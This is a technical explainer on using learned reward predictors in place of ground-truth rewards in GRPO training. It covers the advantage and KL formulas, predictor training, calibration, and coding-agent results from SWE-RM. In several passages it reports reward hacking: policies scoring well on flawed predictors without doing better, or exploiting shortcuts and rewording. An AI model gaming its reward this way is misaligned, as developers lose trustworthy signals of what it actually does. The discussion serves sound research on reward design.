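# Learned reward predictors in place of ground-truth rewards in GRPO training: accuracy, bias and over-optimisation

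## How GRPO uses a reward, and why a predictor may have to supply it

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. The model attempts the same task several times, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. Developers use GRPO mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an attempt succeeded. Many other tasks have no such check, or only a slow or expensive one. For these, a developer can obtain reliable scores for a limited number of attempts, train a second model to predict the scores, and use its predictions as rewards. Some of the predictor's mistakes add noise, which slows learning. Others reward behaviour that only looks like success, and training then makes that behaviour more common.

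### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities in response to feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the training loop. The training program draws a prompt, such as a maths problem, from a dataset. The policy, which is the model in training, writes a complete attempt, called a rollout, which can be anything from a one-line answer to an agent's long session of tool calls. A scoring procedure turns the rollout into a number, called the reward, and the optimiser slightly adjusts the policy's weights. The loop repeats with new rollouts from the updated policy, often for thousands of batches.

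The adjustment has this form:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

Here $\theta$ are the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy writes rollout $o$ in answer to prompt $q$. The gradient gives the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more likely. The advantage $A$ sets the size of the step and whether it makes the rollout more likely (positive $A$) or less likely (negative $A$).

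Algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the earlier standard, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced GRPO, did away with it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation:

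$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$.

If three of eight rollouts of one problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The advantages sum to zero. A rollout's advantage depends on the other rollouts' rewards as well as its own. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65.

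If all eight rollouts get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the policy update. This happens often. For example, a policy that solves a problem nine times in ten will get all eight rollouts right in about 43% of its groups. A problem that the policy never solves gives no signal, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a later report from the same company, reports keeping only those synthetic agent tasks where at least one of 100 attempts had succeeded. Graded rewards produce fewer ties. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes it a design rule for GRPO that the reward should vary whenever the answers in a group differ in quality and should not collapse partial credit into pass or fail.

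### Clipping and the KL penalty

Developers usually generate a large batch of rollouts and take several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the older version that wrote the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, the probability of token $t$ in rollout $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each token then contributes

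$$S_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

and the full objective, averaged over prompts, is

$$F(\theta)=\operatorname{mean}_{i}\left(\frac{S_{i,1}+S_{i,2}+\dots}{|o_i|}\right)$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and the mean runs over the $G$ rollouts of the group.

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% in a correct rollout or fallen by 20% in a wrong one. This limits how far one batch can move the policy, but not how far the policy can drift over thousands of batches.

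The last term, the KL penalty, addresses that drift. It compares the policy with a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before the training began:

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

The term is zero when both models assign the token the same probability and grows as the two probabilities diverge. $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the company's first widely known reasoning model, used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

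*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that the case for the penalty depends on where the reward comes from. A learned reward model is trained on text from the reference model and is accurate on similar text, so the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to what the reward model can score well. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution doesn't need the policy to stay close to the reference model, so the paper sets $\beta$ to zero and saves the memory that the reference model would occupy. *DeepSeek-V3.2* likewise reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics. A developer who replaces the rule with a predictor should reconsider this setting, because the reason for dropping the penalty no longer applies.

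### Dr. GRPO

The same paper on R1-Zero-like training found two biases in the GRPO objective. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Dividing by the length $|o_i|$ spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. This pushes the policy towards longer answers when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right.

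The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. The advantage becomes

$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

and a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, takes the place of $|o_i|$. In the group with three correct rollouts, the advantages are now 0.625 and −0.375. The effect on lopsided groups shows when one adds up the absolute advantages. A group with one correct rollout in eight carries 68% of the total weight of a group with three under GRPO, and 47% under Dr. GRPO.

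In a test that trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems with an automatic answer check, GRPO kept lengthening the responses after the reward had stopped improving much. Dr. GRPO did not, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance. *DeepSeek-V3.2* adopts only part of Dr. GRPO's change. It drops the standard deviation from the objective but keeps the division by length, and still calls the method GRPO.

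### Where a check is missing

These formulas are the same whatever produces $r_i$. In the simplest case, $r_i$ is a verifiable reward, which software computes from a fixed rule or a test. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the policy had to write its final maths answer inside a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known one. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases.

Such a rule needs an answer key, and many tasks have none. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and long agent tasks may have several valid outcomes whose quality depends on context or distant consequences. Even with a good answer key, matching strings is not always enough, because the same answer can appear in different formats (Wolfe, *Group Relative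 Policy Optimization (GRPO)*).

Code can be checked with tests, but someone has to build them, and they catch only the faults they cover. To train its coding agent, *DeepSeek-V3.2* mined millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes from GitHub, filtered them, and had an agent install the software for each. It kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before, which left tens of thousands of environments. Running the tests also takes infrastructure. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company built a platform in which one cluster manages hundreds of thousands of isolated test environments at a time.

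In medicine, law or advanced mathematics, an expert's opinion may be the only real check, but GRPO training produces too many rollouts for experts to read. The main run in *DeepSeek-R1* scored 512 rollouts at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all.

### The predictor and its errors

The true reward is the outcome the designer wants, such as a correct answer, working code or a specialist's approval. A reward predictor is a trained model that scores rollouts in place of the true reward. Papers also call it a reward model, a model-based verifier or a surrogate. Some predictors output a single number, while others, usually called generative reward models, are language models that write an assessment before giving a score.

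When the true reward is simply right or wrong, a predictor can err in two ways. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong rollouts that it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. Suppose that a predictor sees 100 correct and 200 wrong rollouts, rejects 20 of the correct ones and accepts 20 of the wrong ones. Its false-negative rate is 0.2 and its false-positive rate is 0.1. Youden's index combines the two:

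$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

In this case $J$ is 0.7. A perfect predictor has $J = 1$. One that tosses a coin has $J = 0$, and so does one that accepts everything, because its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 1. If the predictor outputs a score, both rates depend on the threshold the developer sets for acceptance.

Fixed rules also make errors. A strict parser that rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2" produces a false negative. If the designer wants sound reasoning, a rule that checks only the final answer produces a false positive whenever flawed reasoning reaches the right number. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give this second problem as one reason for moving beyond final-answer rewards. They add that models trained on such rewards are poor at verifying proofs, with high false-positive rates even when the logical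 flaws are obvious.

### From DeepSeekMath to current practice

GRPO was first used with a learned predictor. *DeepSeekMath* describes a reward model trained from the project's own 7-billion-parameter base model, with labels that came from checking answers. This reward model scored 64 rollouts per question on about 144,000 school and competition maths questions. Training raised the policy's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The predictor was not necessary, since the answers were available. The paper argues that graded scores allow GRPO to reinforce some rollouts more than others, and it shows GRPO beating a simpler method that reinforces all correct answers equally. But that method also never penalises wrong answers, so the comparison cannot establish that a predictor is better than a plain answer check inside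 GRPO. The paper also observes that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, names robustness to noisy rewards as an open problem, and reports experiments with retraining the reward model as the policy changed.

A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* dropped the predictor for reasoning tasks. The reward for its first model, R1-Zero, was the sum of an accuracy check and a format check. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers avoided neural reward models because they had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the policy finds ways to score well without doing better, and because retraining them would have taken more computation and complicated the process.

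The finished R1 model did learn from two predictors on general prompts, a helpfulness model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model trained on 106,000 labelled examples. The team used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

Researchers returned to using learned predictors in mathematics when the goal changed from answers to proofs. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 proof problems and had experts grade a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They trained a verifier to reproduce those grades, then used it as the reward for a proof-writing policy under GRPO. The resulting system, given a large amount of computation to search for and refine its proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, as marked by human experts. Of the recent cases, this is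 the clearest example of a predictor that learned from labelled attempts and then replaced the true reward.

Developers' technical reports since December 2025 describe a division of labour. They include the two DeepSeek reports, *GLM-5* (2026), *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent.

| Report | Where a rule or test gives the reward | Where a model gives the reward |
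|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Reasoning and agent tasks | General tasks, with a separate list of criteria for each prompt |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, instruction following, code | Science and maths answers, open-ended responses, web search, research reports |
| *GLM-5* | Whatever deterministic rules can express | Other aspects of general responses, through outcome and generative reward models |
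| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to verify | Tasks that are hard to verify |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | The part of the data that comes with checking code | Quality of the predictions, on five criteria |

Models have even replaced rules for some tasks. *Step 3.5 Flash* compared a model-based verifier for science and maths answers with Math-Verify, a standard answer-matching program. Over 450 training steps, the model-based verifier gave results 2.0% better on average. The gain is modest, but it comes from a domain where a fixed rule should work best.

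Most newer predictors are language models that grade against written criteria, and only some of them were trained on labelled rollouts of the task. *GLM-5* describes generative reward models as harder to exploit than other reward models but noisier, and combines them with rules and outcome reward models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* mixes the judge's scores with a rule-based check in a ratio of nine to one, and credits the rule-based share with limiting reward hacking.

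*DeepSeek-V4* goes furthest, replacing single-number reward models with the policy itself as the judge of hard-to-verify tasks. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging alongside its answers, and the paper reports robust scoring with little human annotation. Unlike in the older designs, the same weights produce both the rollout and its grade. Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. A policy that grades its own work may well miss the mistakes it tends to make.

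## How a reward predictor is trained from labelled rollouts

A developer builds a reward predictor by supervised learning, with rollouts as the examples and their true rewards as the targets.

### The procedure

The first step is to sample rollouts. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor to judge coding agents. They collected over 400,000 sessions from three policies working on four collections of programming tasks. Only about 100,000 were usable, because many sessions failed, broke off early or contained bad tool calls.

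Each rollout then needs a label. Shum and colleagues ran the tests supplied with each task and marked a rollout as positive if it passed them. They dropped every task that no rollout had solved, because such failures usually come from over-strict tests or vague descriptions. Sometimes no separate labelling step is needed. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict how fast a candidate program will run on a graphics chip. An automated search for faster programs has to time many candidates anyway, and each timing serves as a label.

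The developer then splits the data into training and test sets, and should keep all rollouts of a prompt in the same set. Rollouts of one prompt share a correct answer and difficulty. If they are split between the sets, a predictor can do well on the test by remembering the answer, which doesn't help on new prompts. Shum and colleagues tested on 500 human-verified tasks from a separate benchmark. Khan and colleagues kept their test programs out of the training data, but both sets came from the same six tasks, so their results measure forecasts for new programs on familiar tasks.

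After that the developer fits the model and decides how to turn its output into a reward.

### The loss

For right-or-wrong labels the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. Let $y_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s_i$ be the predictor's score, which a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1. Over $N$ rollouts,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i\log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\,\big]$$

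A correct rollout with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a score of 0.5 adds 0.69. A wrong rollout with a score of 0.999 adds 6.9, so confident mistakes dominate the loss. The loss is lowest when each score equals the share of correct rollouts among those the predictor can't distinguish, so developers read the score as the probability that a rollout is correct.

The score can be read as the probability that a solution is correct only for the mix of rollouts in the training set. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) always trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. If the policy is right only one time in ten, a score of 0.9 from a predictor trained on balanced data corresponds to an even chance, because the odds of 9 to 1 shrink by a factor of nine. This shift doesn't change the order of the scores, but any fixed cut-off then corresponds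 to a different probability.

A classifier of this kind adds a new output layer to a language model. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the model's own vocabulary. They appended a question asking whether the answer was correct and trained the model to write "Yes" or "No" as the next token, with the same loss that trains language models on ordinary text. Shum and colleagues do likewise and use the relative probability of YES as the score:

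$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{YES}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{YES}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{NO}}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{YES}}$ and $\ell_{\text{NO}}$ are the log-probabilities of the two tokens. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.75. The score equals the sigmoid of $\ell_{\text{YES}}-\ell_{\text{NO}}$, the same form as a classifier's score, but training starts from what the model already associates with the two words.

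True rewards with more than two levels need a different training target. Khan and colleagues divided speed-ups into eight ranges and had a language model state a probability for each. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, with one reward for naming the right range and another for putting little probability on wrong ones. Its calibration error fell from 0.44 to about 0.34, so the stated probabilities were still far from reliable.

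### What the predictor reads and what its labels cost

| Kind of predictor | Input | Output | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome classifier | Prompt and rollout | One probability | One per rollout |
| Step-level (process) model | Prompt and the rollout up to each step | One probability per step | One per step |
| Generative verifier | Prompt and rollout | Written assessment, then YES or NO | One per rollout, plus example assessments |
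| Reference-based verifier | Rollout and reference answer, usually also the prompt | Verdict or score | One per rollout, plus a reference answer for every prompt it will ever score |
| Small text scorer | Reference answer and rollout | Score from 0 to 1 | Quality ratings, plus the same reference answers |
| Probe | A model's internal activations on the rollout | One probability | One per rollout |

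Step labels are harder to obtain than outcome labels. *FreePRM* (2025) describes human annotation as accurate but costly, and automatic methods as noisy and computationally intensive. A common automatic method stops the rollout after a step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the result is correct. *SCAN* (2025) argues that this measures the finishing model's ability more than the correctness of the step. A strong model can repair an earlier mistake and make the wrong step look right, and a weak one can fail after a correct step. PRIME, which Yang and colleagues describe, avoids step labels by deriving step rewards from outcome labels.

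Step-level labels do not always give a better predictor than outcome labels. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared outcome and step-level models under one protocol, testing each as a classifier and as a generative verifier. In mathematics, where humans had labelled the steps, the step-level classifier beat the outcome classifier. Across 14 subjects, where a language model had labelled the steps, the two classifiers performed about equally well, the generative outcome verifier was best and the generative step-level verifier was worst. They tested the models only on classification and best-of-n selection, so the results don't settle which kind is best for training a policy.

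Rollout length explains part of the reversal. A step-level model has to combine its step scores into one, and Lee and colleagues take the lowest. If the model wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently of one another, it rejects a flawless 10-step rollout 18% of the time and a flawless 50-step rollout 64% of the time. Lee and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a step-level model's error grows at least linearly with the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays within a fixed bound. Step-level models also tend to miss recoveries. They did particularly badly on the 15.3% of rollouts in the mathematics test set that contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer.

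Reasoning before the verdict lets a generative verifier catch errors that a single score misses. Zhang and colleagues show a solution based on a misreading of "each" in a question about subscription prices. Their classifier scored the wrong answer 0.999, while their generative verifier recomputed the price and scored it 0.0015, averaged over several written assessments. Another language model usually writes the example assessments used to train such a verifier, and the developer keeps those whose verdict matches the known label. Random verdicts would pass this filter half the time, so Zhang and colleagues also showed the writing model a correct solution, but left that solution out of the verifier's training input.

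However, the generative outcome verifier is slower. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, it took 0.057 seconds per rollout, over a hundred times as long as a classifier, which took 0.0005 seconds. For coding agents, the predictor in *SWE-World* (2026) writes something more specific before its verdict. It takes the code of the unit tests as input and writes a simulated test report without running anything. The paper criticises a bare YES/NO score as hard to interpret and sensitive to long, noisy sessions.

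### Reference answers and small scorers

A verifier that is given a reference answer compares two answers instead of judging a solution. General Reasoner, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues survey, trains a small generative verifier for answers that string matching handles badly. With a reference-based verifier, nobody has to write matching rules, but every new training prompt still needs a reference answer.

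For open-ended writing, the reference can be a sample response. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues built PrefBERT, a scorer with 150 million parameters, small enough to add little computation to training. It takes a reference answer and a generated one, without the prompt, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is trained to predict quality ratings $q$ from 1 to 5, rescaled as $(q-1)/4$, and GRPO uses its output directly as the reward.

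GPT-4 rated a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with PrefBERT higher than an untrained 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, but not higher than the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models. Policies rewarded for word overlap with the reference, or for a generic measure of text similarity, ended up worse than before training. A small scorer can therefore be a usable reward, at least where a reference is available. But PrefBERT's input doesn't include the prompt, so its only information about the user's request comes from the reference, and it may undervalue a good answer that takes a different approach.

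### Probes on hidden states

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input in place of the text. The probe of Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, joins the hidden states of all layers for token $t$ and computes two linear functions of them, a token reward $v_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted average

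$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t v_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

which a sigmoid turns into a probability for the cross-entropy loss. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the probe has about 270,000 parameters, and each training set consisted of 6,000 questions with eight rollouts each. When it picked the best of 64 rollouts on the MATH problems, accuracy was 62.6%, against 53.4% for the best of six published reward models. The probe had the advantage of training on rollouts from the same model, but one of the rivals still reached only 50.2% after fine-tuning on the same data. Guo and colleagues did not use the probe to train a policy.

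Two studies from 2026 did use probes in training. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to retract or correct its own false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled a sample of the model's attempts, and probes learned to reproduce those labels. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by a score for legibility and a score for staying on topic. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini throughout.

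Gemini, which also supplied the probes' labels, graded the results and found 58% fewer false claims. Most of that reduction came from the surrounding system, which flagged doubtful claims, inserted corrections into the text and chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained policy alone made 10% fewer false claims. It was trained with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO.

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used GRPO with a probe that detects padding. To label the probe's training data, they interrupted rollouts after each step and forced an answer. Once the forced answer was correct, every later step counted as padding. The resulting probes had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 on held-out data. During GRPO training, a correct rollout kept its reward of 1 only if its average padding score was below a threshold, so the probe filtered the true reward rather than replacing it. On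 a set of programming problems, the share of rollouts that the probe flagged fell from 27% to 8%. A judge with no access to the probe's scores also found less padding. The final policy's accuracy on those problems was 18.3%, against 21.4% without the filter, although peak accuracy during training was higher with the filter.

Both teams run the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and read the hidden states from that copy. If the probe read the policy's own hidden states, training could raise the reward by changing those states without improving the text. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also freezes its scorer so that the reward function stays the same while the policies change.

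### Correctness labels and preference labels

Many public reward models learned from comparisons, where a person or a model marked one of two responses as better. The standard loss, named after Bradley and Terry, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $r(x,y)$ the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would change nothing, so the score has no natural zero point and states no probability of being correct. Liang and colleagues pass such scores through a sigmoid to bring them between 0 and 1, but a value of 0.8 still doesn't mean that 80% of such responses are good.

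GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any constant offset in the predicted rewards that all rollouts of a prompt share. A fixed acceptance threshold doesn't correct for this offset, so it can be lenient on one prompt and strict on another.

Pairwise comparisons and ratings of single responses also carry different information. When both responses in a comparison are wrong, one is still labelled as better, and the predictor learns whatever made it more appealing. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a user asked for 66 words. A preference-trained model scored a 688-word response at 0.37 and a 58-word one at 0.22, while human raters gave them 1 and 4 out of 5. PrefBERT, which learned from ratings of single responses, ranked the two in the same order as the human raters.

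Generative judges can also learn from comparisons. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a judge that reads two responses, picks the most important criteria, re-examines both responses and names the better one. The judge's reward is 0 when its choice matches the human label and −1 when it doesn't. A judge that only compares pairs would need up to 28 comparisons to rank a group of eight rollouts.

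### From score to reward

A developer can pass a continuous score straight to GRPO or first apply a threshold, giving a reward of 1 to every rollout that scores above it and 0 to the rest. Suppose all eight rollouts of a prompt are correct and score 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. The differences may reflect only phrasing. Their standard deviation is only 0.019, so standard GRPO gives the top rollout an advantage of 1.60, more than the 1.29 a correct rollout gets in a group where three of eight succeed. With a threshold of 0.5, all eight get the same reward and cause no update. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give the top rollout an advantage of 0.03 without a threshold.

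With a threshold of 0.5, if the rollouts on a hard prompt score between 0.05 and 0.45, they all get a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from them, even though the predictor scored some higher than others. The threshold also gives scores of 0.51 and 0.99 the same full reward, while 0.49 gets nothing. Where the threshold is set determines which errors the predictor makes. At an untuned threshold of 0.7, the probes that Prasad and colleagues used to flag false claims were right 85% of the time but caught only 56% of the false claims.

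The developer can also apply a threshold earlier, when making the labels. If two of eight continuations from a step reach the right answer, *SCAN* labels the step correct because it requires only one success, while *ReARTeR* (2025) labels it wrong because it requires more than half to succeed.

### How errors get in

A predictor learns to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by rule-based checkers were correct. It also reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set of step labels, are wrong. Outcome labels also mark flawed reasoning as correct when it ends in the right answer, which *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls one-sided noise.

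How much this matters depends on whether the label errors follow a pattern. If they are random, the best possible score for a rollout with probability $p$ of being correct is

$$s = f + J\,p$$

where $f$ is the labeller's false-positive rate and $J$ its Youden's index. With tests that accept 10% of wrong rollouts and reject 5% of correct ones, scores run from 0.10 to 0.95 and not from 0 to 1, but their order is right. Shum and colleagues expect a large and varied dataset to average out the noise in their test labels, and for random errors that is reasonable. If the tests always miss one kind of bug, however, the predictor learns to approve that bug, and more data from the same tests only makes it surer.

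Training on too few rollouts can also leave a predictor poorly calibrated. A version of the SWE-RM predictor trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of the version trained on 100,000. Generative verifiers seem to need less data than classifiers. When Lee and colleagues trained both on one subject at a time, the classifiers lost much of their accuracy, while the generative verifiers lost little.

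The source of the rollouts also matters, because each policy makes its own typical mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one, presumably because the strong model's errors are harder to spot. Shum and colleagues found that mixing rollouts from several policies gave the best overall balance.

Long rollouts may not fit in the predictor's context window. With a 32,000-token window, the SWE-RM predictor could score only 12.5% of the coding sessions, and it needed 128,000 tokens to score 99.5%. If the training program gives unscored rollouts a reward of zero, it penalises long correct solutions along with the failures. Truncating long rollouts to fit may remove the step that decided the outcome.

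The hardest errors to notice come from shortcuts, which are features that correlate with correctness in the training set without causing it. For example, if a policy writes longer answers when it fails to solve a problem, a predictor can lower its loss by rewarding brevity. Splitting the training and test sets by prompt doesn't expose this, because the test rollouts come from the same policy and show the same pattern. A better check is to alter the rollouts. Lee and colleagues kept the final step of each rollout and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other rollouts. The accuracy of their outcome models dropped sharply, so these models were not relying on the final answer alone. Rewording the responses can test for reliance on style. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy was trained with GRPO against a step-level model, and 43% of its gain in reward disappeared when its responses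 were reworded.

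## Which measures of accuracy matter for training

Developers usually choose between reward predictors for GRPO training by best-of-n selection, which means sampling n rollouts for each prompt, keeping the one with the highest score and counting how often it is correct. Shum and colleagues found that this test can miss differences that determine whether training works. In best-of-n selection, two of their predictors for coding agents, A and B, raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with A as the reward improved the policy steadily, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

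Two further measures distinguished the predictors. AUC is the probability that a random correct rollout scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. To calculate calibration error, Shum and colleagues sorted the rollouts into ten bins by score, took the gap between the average score and the share of correct rollouts in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of rollouts in its bin. If a bin holds 100 rollouts with an average score of 0.9 and only 60 are correct, its gap is 0.3.

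A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. B gave low scores to many successful rollouts and high scores to many failed ones. Best-of-n selection hides most of these errors because it depends only on which rollout scores highest, whereas GRPO uses the score of every rollout in the group.

Both predictors learned from 20,000 examples. A's training data had two correct rollouts for each wrong one and came from several policies and task collections. B's had one correct rollout for every four wrong ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 generated all of them on a single collection. The policy being trained was a Qwen model, so B had to score rollouts unlike those it had learned from.

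### How the training data changes each measure

Shum and colleagues varied the training data and measured each predictor on 500 tasks with 32 rollouts per task. Predictors trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse at selection as the pool size n grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual rollouts and one wrong rollout with a very high score is enough to make the selection wrong. With more than 20,000 examples, selection improved as n grew. The gains in selection from adding data levelled off at about 25,000 examples, but calibration and the separation between correct and wrong rollouts kept improving up to 100,000.

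The table shows the effect of the label ratio and of the policies that generated the training rollouts. The predictors scored rollouts from two Qwen3-Coder models, Flash and Max.

| Training data | AUC, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct : 1 wrong | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
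| 1 : 1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1 : 2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1 : 4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1 : 8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |
| Rollouts from the tested model | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Rollouts from Claude | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Rollouts from both | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 59.6% | 70.2% |

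The label ratio changed calibration far more than AUC or selection, probably mostly because it changed how common success was in the training data. With one correct rollout for every eight wrong ones, about 11% of the training rollouts succeed, but Max solves 67% of the tasks in a single attempt. The difference of 0.56 is close to the measured calibration error of 0.541. A predictor trained on this ratio underestimates the chance of success for nearly every rollout, but ranks the rollouts almost as well as predictors trained on other ratios.

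Mixing policies gave the highest AUC on both models but the lowest best-of-32 result on Max. One percentage point in best-of-32 is only five tasks, so much of the variation may be chance.

### Training with tests, a predictor or both

Shum and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for the main training runs, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They trained it with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes the probability ratio for a whole rollout instead of for each token. GSPO calculates advantages the same way as standard GRPO.

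The combined reward added the predictor's score $s$, between 0 and 1, to the test result. A rollout that solved the task received $1+s$, one that failed received $s$, and one that never finished received $s-0.5$. A failed rollout could therefore never receive a higher reward than a successful one. The predictor could only rank rollouts within each outcome and narrow or reverse the gap between failed and unfinished ones. In a group where all 16 rollouts pass or all 16 fail, all differences in reward come from the predictor.

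On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 human-verified tasks, the policy trained with both rewards solved 54.8% of tasks in one attempt, against 51.8% for tests alone. With the predictor alone, the policy improved faster at first but levelled off at a weaker result, which the paper attributes to errors in the scores. The four policies also took other coding benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
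|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and predictor | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Predictor only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated predictor | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

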